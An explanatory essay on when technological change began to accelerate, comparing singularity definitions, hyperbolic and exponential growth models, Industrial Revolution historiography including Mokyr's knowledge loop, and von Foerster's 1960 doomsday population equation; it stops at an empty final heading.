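# When did technological change begin to accelerate? The Industrial Revolution, AI feedback loops and the idea of a singularity

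## What acceleration and singularity mean

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Most writers who use the term place that point in this century and connect it with artificial intelligence. They tend to think that technological change has been accelerating for some time, but they disagree about how long. Some date the start to steam power and factories, around 1800. Others think the acceleration is as old as humanity, that it came in a few separate steps, or that the acceleration that matters begins only when machines do the research that improves machines.

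Proposed dates for the singularity differ by more than a century. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened, that it is usually called the industrial revolution, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". A year later he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). We need to define the term to tell whether Shalizi and Altman disagree about history or are using one word for two things.

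### Growth, acceleration and infinity

Economists usually state a growth rate as a percentage per year. On that measure, a rise from 1 to 2 and a rise from 2 to 4 are the same growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this relative growth and distinguishes it from absolute growth, on which a rise from 1 to 2 is the same as a rise from 2 to 3. The choice of measure matters because exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms.

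Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. An economy that grows 3.5 percent a year doubles about every 20 years, whatever its size. It adds more each year than the year before, but its percentage rate stays the same. To date the start of acceleration, we have to define it more strictly, as a rise in the percentage rate itself. An exponential curve has no such rise, and any stretch of it looks like any other when rescaled, so it makes no sense to ask when it began to accelerate. This is a problem for writers who, like Altman, describe progress as both exponential and accelerating.

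In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size so strongly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares a quantity that doubles every 20 years with one whose doubling time halves at each doubling, from 20 years to 10, then 5. Both start at size 1 in year 0.

| Size | Year reached if every doubling takes 20 years | Year reached if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
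|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 38.75 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |

The second quantity's first *n* doublings take 20 + 10 + 5 + … years, a total of 40 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ). Each doubling takes half the time remaining before year 40, and the quantity passes any given size before then. The smooth curve through these points is the hyperbola 40/(40 − *t*), where *t* is the year. It has no finite value in year 40. Its growth rate is proportional to its size: 2.5 percent a year at size 1, 5 percent at size 2 and 10 percent at size 4.

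The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. In year 10 the exponential is at 1.41 and the hyperbola is at 1.33. That gap of about 6 percent is probably smaller than the error in any estimate of world output before modern statistics.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives an equation for the growth of knowledge that covers both cases: *X*′ = *gX*^φ. Here *X* is the stock of knowledge, *X*′ is the amount added per year, *g* is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2. Even with φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before, so a quantity that first doubles in 20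 years reaches infinity after about 300 years.

Nothing real becomes infinite, and some economists reject any growth equation that implies infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because a model can fit well for a long period and fail only near the date when it reaches infinity. On that view, the infinity is an idealisation. It implies that the growth pattern must change by that date, but not what the new pattern will be. Thorstad describes a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which continued hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

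Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. In an example of hyperbolic growth from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the intelligence of an AI system doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

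### Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

The word "singularity" came into this subject through a memoir of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and electronic computing and who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

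The sentence about a singularity is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often treat it as a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam puts quotation marks around von Neumann's remark in the preceding sentence, that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, but not around this one. He also does not date the conversation or say which speaker chose the word "singularity". In a letter of 30 December 1957, Ulam told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that the draft of the memoir was "written in haste" for a deadline, though there would be time for changes.

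Ulam's sentence describes acceleration in both technology and the human way of life. He doesn't quantify either or name a cause, probably because the sentence comes from a passage on von Neumann's range as a talker and records how the trend looked to people discussing it. Readers have since proposed their own causes or argued over which one von Neumann had in mind. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* did much to spread the term, thought von Neumann meant normal progress. Vinge himself saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

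Von Neumann (1955) discusses the causes of acceleration in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which describes an "accelerating industrial revolution" under way since the mid-eighteenth century. It consisted of cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and faster communication, and each advance made the other two more effective. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own later rate. Because human reaction times and habits hardly changed, people mostly used the extra speed to do things over a larger area in the same time, and the size of the Earth limited how far this could go. Von Neumann expected the resulting political and military crisis to develop far beyond earlier patterns by 1980. If his conversation with Ulam drew on the same ideas, the acceleration in the founding remark began around 1750 and did not depend on artificial intelligence. The resemblance suggests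 a link, but Ulam's sentence does not confirm one.

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The hyperbola's blow-up in year 40 is a milder kind of singularity, called a pole. Ulam may have used the phrase "essential singularity" loosely. Taken strictly, it suggests a point past which nobody can say what comes next, which is one of the meanings later writers gave to "singularity".

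### Three meanings of singularity

By the 2000s those meanings had multiplied. In a September 2007 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky 2007).

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds at its core that technology feeds on itself, so that change is faster today than 500 years ago and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which a forecaster can read off when artificial intelligence will arrive. (A steady exponential is not acceleration in the strict sense, so the school's name fits its core claim better than its favourite curve.)

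Yudkowsky's second school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer cannot see. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that technology will soon produce something smarter, which will make the future very strange. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning no human can foresee what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky credits this view to Vinge.

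In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would produce a rapid run of ever more capable ones. Yudkowsky argues more generally that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process would then continue until it met a physical limit. If the average were 0.9, a first improvement would lead to about ten in all before the process died out.

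Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The strong event horizon view rules out this forecast, and under the strong intelligence explosion view, the progress it predicts is far too slow.

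The three meanings imply different dates. If Yudkowsky's comparison is right, accelerating change must be thousands of years old. An intelligence explosion cannot start until the feedback loop closes. The event horizon does not require acceleration, since, as Sandberg points out, machine intelligence that rose by the same amount every year would still eventually overtake a fixed human level. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature and finds that the same three groups are the major ones. One of the other meanings is the inflexion point, when technological change is at its fastest and starts to slow. A singularity in that sense could already have happened. Yudkowsky dismisses this meaning as a definition with no argument attached.

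### A test for singularity claims

Because "singularity" has so many meanings, it helps to set a minimum that any claim must meet. For the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others to spell out their claims. The accounts disagreed about causes, timescale and whether a singularity is an event or a period, but they all involved acceleration and discontinuity. The editors took these two features together as necessary and sufficient for a singularity hypothesis. In Thorstad's three-part version of the test, anyone claiming a singularity must name a quantity, say that its growth will accelerate, and say what break in human history will follow.

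Writers differ most over which quantity is accelerating. Eden and colleagues list computations per second per dollar (Kurzweil), the growth rate of the economy (the economist Robin Hanson), total output of goods and services (the futurist Alvin Toffler) and energy rate density, a measure of energy flow (the physicist Eric Chaisson). In 1904, the historian Henry Adams used coal consumption. Thorstad objects to claims about the general intelligence of artificial agents, which many advocates expect to rise several orders of magnitude above the human level. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Technological progress could speed up a great deal without any machine becoming a thousand times as intelligent as a person,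 so evidence for this version of the hypothesis might not answer Thorstad's objection.

People also disagree about what kind of break would count as a singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech Research Group, rejected Altman's statement that the singularity is here, arguing that AI systems do not yet set their own goals or sustain themselves. Altman means a transition during which people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. The two could agree on every measurement of what AI can do and still disagree about the singularity. Chaisson accepts the acceleration and expects superhuman minds, but does not consider them a special break on a cosmic scale.

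In a later report, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) adds superintelligence to acceleration and discontinuity as a third common feature, and explains that the earlier definition left it out because it seemed to be implied. The earlier definition is more useful for dating a singularity, because requiring superintelligence would rule out Shalizi's nineteenth-century singularity by definition, without any examination of the historical evidence.

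Many of the rival dates are compatible once we know which quantity each one describes. In a hypothetical country, population grows 0.1 percent a year until 1600 and 0.5 percent afterwards, while output per person stays flat until 1800 and then grows 1 percent a year. Total output therefore grows 0.1 percent a year until 1600, 0.5 percent until 1800 and about 1.5 percent after that. A historian who tracks total output will date the first acceleration to 1600, one who tracks output per person will date it to 1800, and both will be right. A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. An industry that makes up 0.1 percent of an economy and doubles every year grows at a constant rate, but it adds 0.1 percentage points to the economy's growth in the first year and 1.6 in the fifth.

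Shalizi and Altman differ in much this way. Shalizi writes about how industry, markets and bureaucracies remade human life, and Altman about the capability of AI systems, so Shalizi's end date of 1918 and Altman's start date in the 2020s can both be right. Two writers contradict each other only if they give different dates for the acceleration of the same quantity, such as output per person. Historical records can in principle settle that kind of disagreement, but they cannot by themselves show which acceleration was the decisive one, because that depends on which quantity matters most.

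## The case that the break came with the Industrial Revolution

Many historians and economists think the decisive change in the pace of technology came with industrialisation, sometime between 1750 and 1870. In their view, useful inventions had appeared occasionally for thousands of years without much lasting effect on how people lived, and then invention became continuous within about a century. This was an acceleration in the strict sense only if the rate of change itself rose around that time. Writers of the period are often cited as witnesses to that rise, but they are less clear about it than one might expect.

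### Nineteenth-century witnesses

The economist Thomas Malthus held that population grows geometrically (by a constant ratio, as in 1, 2, 4, 8) and outruns the food supply. In 1844 Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, replied that science grows geometrically too, because each generation adds knowledge in proportion to what it inherits, just as population grows in proportion to the number of people already alive. He attributed much of the century's progress in agriculture to chemistry, particularly the work of Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig.

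In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan applied similar reasoning to the whole of human history. He wrote that progress had been "essentially geometrical" throughout, because every item of knowledge helped people to acquire more. He supposed that humanity was 100,000 years old and gave at least 60,000 of those years to the earliest stage, 20,000 to the next, 15,000 to the following two together, and about 5,000 to civilisation. He called the earlier stages savagery and barbarism and ranked living peoples by them, a scheme that anthropologists have since abandoned. Morgan knew about the steam engine, the power loom and the telegraph, but he did not think they dwarfed the achievements of the ancient world. He even suspected that the earliest people had made the largest gains relative to what they started with. Steady geometric growth implies something like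 this, because if knowledge doubles at equal intervals, 60 percent of the doublings fall in the first 60 percent of the time.

Engels and Morgan both describe a feedback loop, but not a break around 1800. Their loop is the φ = 1 case of Sandberg's equation, which gives steady exponential growth with no starting date.

In *A Law of Acceleration*, the historian Henry Adams (1904) took coal as the measure of progress. He estimated that the world's coal output, measured by the power people got from it, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Those six doublings make a 64-fold rise in power. But a ton of coal gave three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, so on his figures the tonnage rose only 16- to 21-fold and doubled about every 14 or 15 years.

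Adams also offered the ocean steamer as a check. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which Adams called accurate enough for his purposes. But the calculation cannot confirm the ten-year rate, because he assumed that rate to get the 234 and gave no horsepower for any real ship of 1835.

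| Period | Doubling time Adams used | Growth per year | His basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–1900 | 10 years | 7.2% | Rough figures for coal power |
| 1820–1840 | 10 years | 7.2% | The same rate, carried backward |
| 1400–1800 | 25 or 50 years | 2.8% or 1.4% | A guess |
| Before 1400 | None given | Hardly measurable | Scattered inventions and buildings |

Adams's law of acceleration describes ordinary exponential growth for the years in which he had figures. The growth rate rises only between the eighteenth century and the nineteenth, where he was comparing a guess for the earlier century with coal figures for the later one. He admitted that before 1820 "the statistician failed", and that for the eighteenth century theory could "assume what it likes".

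Adams did not believe there was a break. He thought a stone arrowhead was as good evidence for his law of acceleration as a steam engine, and that the law reached back into "indefinite antiquity", through ages when the motion was too slight to detect. In his view, the nineteenth century added the first means of measuring it. Anyone dating an acceleration can easily mistake the start of the records for the start of the change.

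Five years later Adams proposed a much steeper curve. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dated 1 January 1909 and printed after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), compares periods of thought to ice, water and steam. Adams supposed that thought moves through such phases by a law of squares, with each phase's length in years being the square root of the one before. The Mechanical Phase, which he dated from Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, ran for 300 years from 1600 to 1900. The Religious Phase before it must then have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last √300, or about 17.5 years, and end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is a little over four, so a final Ethereal Phase would be over by 1921, when thought would have gone as far as it could.

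Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the Ethereal Phase would end in about 2025. His arithmetic is right, since 400 years from 1600 ends in 2000, √400 adds 20 years, and √20 adds about four and a half. He called the difference negligible, presumably because the last phase would still be very short, though it would end more than a century later.

These dates depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the square root of the same period in months, 3,600, is 60 months, or five years. If Adams had counted in centuries, the next phase would last 173 years. He treated the exercise as an experiment for physicists to correct, and it is useful today mostly as evidence of how the nineteenth century looked to someone who had lived through most of it. He reckoned that by any scientific measure society was moving a thousand times faster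 in 1900 than in 1800, which is ten doublings in a hundred years.

### When people began to feel that time was speeding up

Adams, who was born in 1838, recalled that before he was six he had seen the arrival of the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph. The sense that change is speeding up seems to be older than his generation.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck traced the break through language and ideas about time. His book of essays *Futures Past*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1985, contrasts a "space of experience", what people have learned from the past, with a "horizon of expectation", what they think the future may bring. In a village where children farm as their grandparents did, the two nearly coincide. Koselleck thought that they diverged in the late eighteenth century. His German publisher, Suhrkamp,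 summarises the change as people having less and less time to gather new experience and adapt. Koselleck also noticed that until the 1780s Germans spoke of the history of something in particular, such as France or Charlemagne, and only then began to speak of history in general.

Koselleck called the transition to modernity the *Sattelzeit*, or saddle time. Raimo, reporting on a panel of historians who discussed Koselleck's influence, dates it to roughly 1750 to 1850. Those dates fit the Industrial Revolution well, but they also include the French Revolution, which could have given people the same feeling even without industrialization.

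At least one person described acceleration before both revolutions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, quotes the English philosopher David Hartley, who believed that knowledge was spreading through all ranks and nations with "an ever accelerating velocity". Hartley died in 1757, before James Watt improved the steam engine. Mokyr also notes that British incomes grew only modestly during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution, and that growth in income per person rose to about 1.1 percent a year only after 1830. So people reported acceleration several decades before incomes showed a large change. They may have been responding to politics and print, or to changes in a few industries that were still too small to noticeably raise national income.

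The sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration that are often confused: faster technology, faster change in society, and a faster pace of life. Faster technology saves time, which should slow the pace of life unless people use the technology to do more. Someone who can write a letter in half the time, but writes three times as many, spends 50 percent more time on letters. People can therefore feel increasingly rushed because of how they use a technology, even if it has stopped improving.

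Steady growth can also sustain the feeling of acceleration. If income per person grows 1.5 percent a year, it rises about 2.4-fold in 60 years, and every generation grows old in a much richer world than the one it was born into. People who had known only stagnation would notice the start of such growth as a real acceleration. Their grandchildren might say with as much conviction that everything was speeding up, even though the growth rate had not changed. Koselleck's evidence is therefore good for dating the change in people's experience of time, but much weaker for dating when technology began to accelerate.

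### The singularity as a past event

Shalizi argues in a short post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity is already over, an idea he calls a "semi-crank pet notion". He takes the features that people expect of a future singularity and finds each of them in the nineteenth century.

Shalizi begins with technology that grows exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it far. Adams, a gifted historian whose curve ended in 1921, is a good example of this failure. Shalizi's next feature is a disorienting transformation of human life, including ecology, social organisation and the way people think. He then lists the end of the old constraints of space and time. Adams made nearly the same point in 1909, writing that the telegraph "had annihilated both space and time".

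Shalizi also counts the fusion of humans with machines, without giving an example. His last two items are the vast systems of information-processing and control that emerged in the nineteenth century, namely markets and modern bureaucracies, and the relentless tendency of these systems to expand and draw in more of the world.

Shalizi does not explain why he ends all this in 1918. The date probably follows from his use of "the long nineteenth century", historians' term for the period from the French Revolution to the end of the First World War in 1918. Everything on his list had appeared in the industrial countries by then, so 1918 is a plausible date for the completion of a change in how people lived. He does not say that technological growth ended then, and 1918 would be a poor date for that. He names no quantity and gives no rates, so he makes a case for a break in history but not for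 an acceleration.

The economist Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that before 1800 the economy changed too slowly to matter much in the history of any one century. People produced and consumed in much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a historian needed a span of perhaps 500 years to see economic change at all. But from about 1750, economic change became the driving force in the history of single centuries.

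DeLong's evidence is largely about the work people do. For most of history nearly everyone farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built. In the richest cities today only a small and shrinking minority do such work, mostly by controlling machines, which is perhaps the most literal sense in which humans and machines have fused. The majority teach, nurse, entertain, do research and coordinate one another. Growth rates do not capture this change in kind, which is the best support for using a word as strong as "singularity".

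DeLong divides the change into two stages. The British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. He stresses that the process was incomplete. Of the 7.2 billion people then alive, at least a quarter still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and only 10 percent lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

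DeLong later preferred 1870 as the turning point. In the book *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), he argued that the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and global transport and communication came together around then, and that invention only afterwards outpaced population growth by enough to lift most people out of poverty. Yet in a note added when he republished the 2013 essay, he dates "the real singularity in human history" to 1776–1914. The dates differ because the factory and the improved steam engine belong to the late eighteenth century, and organised research to the late nineteenth.

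### Mokyr's knowledge loop

Any explanation of a change this large must account for why invention did not die down again as it had before. The best-known explanation is Mokyr's. On 13 October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded him half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of how new products displace old ones.

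Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes nature and explains why things work, such as the fact that air has weight. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for doing or making something, such as a recipe or the design of a pump. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. This base may be very narrow, as when people discover a technique by accident and know only that it works.

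Further invention becomes easier when people understand more about why techniques work. They can avoid projects that cannot succeed, such as Isaac Newton's attempts to turn other metals into gold, and they can see which part of a working technique to alter. If their understanding does not grow, improvements become harder to find and eventually stop. Mokyr thinks this is why earlier bursts of invention faded. Europe before 1750 had, in his words, "mining without geology" and "farming without soil science", and people who did not know why their methods worked could improve them only so far.

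In Mokyr's view, the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other because knowledge became easier to find. Seventeenth-century scientists had started to publish their results and methods openly. In the eighteenth century, encyclopaedias, technical manuals and scientific societies brought together people who knew things and people who made things. Perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 men belonged to learned societies that dealt at least partly with science. The British Society of Arts, founded in 1754, gave inventors more than 6,200 prizes in its first 30 years. It refused to consider anyone who had taken out a patent, because it wanted inventions to be free to use.

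Politics had to change as well. Before 1750, Mokyr argues, a region that grew rich tended to attract invaders, tax collectors and monopolists, who took the gains and often destroyed their source. He calls this negative institutional feedback. If this feedback had stayed as strong, better knowledge would have brought only limited benefits.

On this theory, the famous inventions of 1765 to 1790 matter less than what followed them. Mokyr imagines a Europe that adopted cotton-spinning machines, cheap wrought iron and stationary steam engines, then made little further progress for centuries, much as had happened after the inventions of the fifteenth century. In fact, engineers after 1820 improved the machines and put them to new uses, including railways, and incomes began to grow faster from about 1830.

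### Steam engines and thermodynamics

The loop is easiest to follow in the history of steam power. Blacksmiths, millwrights and instrument makers built the first engines, which date from 1712, with very little theory but some help from science. According to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize organisation's popular account of Mokyr's work, people used new insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums to improve the steam engine.

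For the next century practice was ahead of theory. Engineers knew that some engines burned much less coal than others but could not explain why. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared an efficient high-pressure engine with a low-pressure one of Watt's type, and from the difference he worked out an early form of the second law of thermodynamics. French readers ignored him. His work arrived second-hand and in translation in Britain, where builders of very large engines in Manchester and Glasgow were looking for help from theory.

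James Joule, a brewer's son from industrial Lancashire, then measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius reconciled Joule's results with Carnot's, and by 1850 the subject was a science, which William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) named thermodynamics. In 1859 the Scottish engineer William Rankine put it into a manual for builders of steam engines. Mokyr credits the manual with many improvements to actual engines, which completed the loop from engines to science and back.

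The theory gave engineers a limit that they could not easily have found by trial and error. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of the steam and *T*c is the temperature at which the engine gives off its waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and waste heat at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 percent, however well the builder makes the parts. Raising the steam to 180°C lifts the limit to about 31 percent. An engineer who knows this will work on hotter steam, and will also know how much efficiency is left to gain.

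Rankine's manual came 35 years after Carnot's question and 147 years after the first engines. This delay is the loop's generation time, the time one full trip around it takes. Mokyr's example of canned food shows a similar delay. The French inventor Nicolas Appert found in 1795 that food would keep if he sealed it in bottles and heated it, but nobody could explain why until Louis Pasteur's work on microorganisms in the early 1860s. Once researchers understood the cause, they could work out the right temperatures. One of them raised the temperature for canning peas from 232 to 242 degrees Fahrenheit, which cut the share of spoiled cans from 5 percent to 0.07 percent.

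Techniques can also help science directly by providing instruments. After Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, chemists used electric current to separate one element after another. By 1830, Joseph Lister's father, an amateur optician, had developed a better way of combining microscope lenses, which reduced average distortion from 19 percent to 3 percent. This eventually helped Pasteur and others establish that germs cause disease. These new tools made many later discoveries easier, so the loop improved the means of research as well as the products.

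### When the loop turned positive

These examples are a problem for anyone who dates the break to 1760 or 1800, because most of them became useful only later. Thermodynamics reached working engineers in 1859 and the germ theory came after that, so neither can explain the cotton mills. Mokyr accepts this. He finds few important inventions, before or after 1800, that came directly from great scientific discoveries, and he thinks science became decisive, even in some branches of production, only after 1870. In the mid-eighteenth century the Scottish chemist William Cullen promised that chemical theory would guide industry, and manufacturers paid to hear him, but as late as 1790 the best chemists could not tell dyers much about why colours faded.

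Mokyr answers that early industry borrowed the methods and attitudes of science more than its results. Engineers learned to measure carefully, look for general principles and publish. Much of the propositional knowledge they used came from workshops rather than universities. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because attitudes leave less evidence than formulas do.

Mokyr's feedback loop now has one quantitative test, Koschnick's (2025) *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* Koschnick analysed the wording of about 300,000 English publication titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800 to estimate how innovative publications were and how far knowledge spilled over between theory and practice. The feedback between the two became positive by the middle of the eighteenth century, as Mokyr had proposed.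 Titles are weak evidence of what an inventor knew, and the data cover one country and stop before Carnot. Still, the result makes it less likely that the loop is just a pattern read into a few famous cases in hindsight, and it puts the start of the loop well before the growth in incomes.

British incomes show that growth must have sped up at some point between 1590 and 1890. Income per person was about $4,100 in 1890, in 1990 prices, and then grew about 1.4 percent a year. Mokyr calculates that if it had grown at the same rate for the previous 300 years, the average income in 1590 would have been $61 a year, which is absurdly low. The calculation doesn't show when in those 300 years growth sped up, so estimates of English productivity are needed to narrow the range.

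The Nobel Prize account describes almost no growth in income per person in Britain and Sweden from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, and then growth of around 1.5 percent a year over the past 200 years. It calls this modern growth "remarkably stable". At that rate, income doubles about every 47 years. If that is right, growth in the countries that led the Industrial Revolution accelerated only once, from roughly zero to a steady rate. Growth there has even slowed in recent decades.

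Mokyr is less definite. He writes that rapid "and perhaps accelerating" change has become the norm, and he compares the break to a phase transition, the same image from physics that Adams used in 1909. In such a transition a system moves from one stable pattern to another, as water does when it boils. A sudden break of this kind can have slow causes. Mokyr describes a model by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil in which a growing population gradually raises the rate of invention. For a long time living standards hardly change, because people respond to each gain by having more children. Eventually the stagnation can't last, and the economy moves quite quickly to a pattern of high education and rapid progress.

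### Upheaval and intelligence

The obvious objection to Shalizi is that his list describes an upheaval but leaves out intelligence. Vinge and Good were both thinking of minds that surpass ours. The nineteenth century brought enormous change, but a steam engine cannot design another steam engine, and human beings still did all the inventing.

Shalizi's point about markets and bureaucracies is a partial answer. When frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises, and millions of people drink less coffee or switch to tea. Most of them have never heard of the frost, and nobody has worked out how much each should give up. In a large government office, clerks apply rules to one file at a time and together produce decisions that none of them could have reached alone. These systems process information on a scale that no human mind can match, and they often operate without regard for the people inside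 them. Shalizi concedes that they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", but he thinks they are strange in exactly the way people expect a superhuman machine to be.

This answer seems right if a singularity means that people come to live among powerful systems they do not understand or control. The nineteenth century had one in that sense. The answer is weaker against the part of the objection about self-improvement. Traders wanted faster news of prices and bought telegraph services to get it, so markets helped pay for their own improvement. But engineers had to invent the telegraph, and richer markets did not make those engineers any cleverer.

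Mokyr's loop is closer to what the objector has in mind, because knowledge in that loop does improve the means of getting more knowledge. Better lenses, cheaper books and batteries all made later research easier. Mokyr regards the computer as a continuation of the same process, since it can solve equations that had limited the use of theory in engineering. But the nineteenth-century loop still depended on human thought, and no instrument removed that limit. Carnot had to wonder about fuel, someone had to translate his work, and Joule, Clausius and Rankine each had to spend years on the problem, so progress could be no faster than a few dozen people could think and write to one another.

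## The case that acceleration is as old as humanity

If human thought limits the pace of invention, invention should speed up as the number of people grows. Writers who start from this idea tend to see the Industrial Revolution as a late part of an acceleration that began when people first made tools. They think the growth rate was too low for anyone to notice for most of that time. Henry Adams believed much the same in 1904, but he had only guesses for the centuries before coal statistics. In 1960 three researchers tested the idea on population estimates going back to the time of Christ.

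### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

A population with fixed birth and death rates grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two. Biologists usually add that crowding lowers this rate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their numbers level off. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that crowding might instead raise the growth rate of human populations, because people can talk to one another. Creatures that communicate poorly mostly compete, but people can form coalitions, and a big enough coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could then protect its members better and improve their living conditions, which would make it grow faster.

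So they let the growth rate rise in proportion to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the number of people and *k* is a constant that they estimated from the data. A population that follows this rule reaches infinity at a finite date, which they called doomsday. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another, and looked for the curve that came closest to them all. The result was

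*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

In 1958 there were 68.87 years left. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 66.0, and dividing 179 billion by 66.0 gives a population of 2.7 billion. Because the exponent is close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The doubling that starts in 1958 takes 35 years, the next 17, and the one after that less than nine.

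The table compares the formula with later estimates. The economist Michael Kremer compiled the estimates for years up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Population on the formula | Estimated population | Yearly growth on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million | 0.05% |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million | 0.10% |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million | 0.19% |
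| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million | 0.44% |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.78% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

This curve has no break in 1800. The growth rate had already risen about ninefold since the year 1, but it started so low that the formula adds only 13 percent to the population in the 60 years after 1500, which hardly anyone would have noticed in a lifetime. It adds 89 percent in the 60 years after 1900. So even if growth followed a smooth hyperbola, people could easily come to believe that it had begun in their grandparents' time.

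Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the curve was visible long before factories existed. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If they were right, population was already following the same pattern in the ninth century as in the twentieth.

The formula fits the later estimates less well, because they put almost twice as many people in the ancient world as it does. The evidence supports the general shape of the curve better than any date for its end. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer with an adjustable version of the formula, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 fits the history reasonably well too.

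### After 13 November 2026

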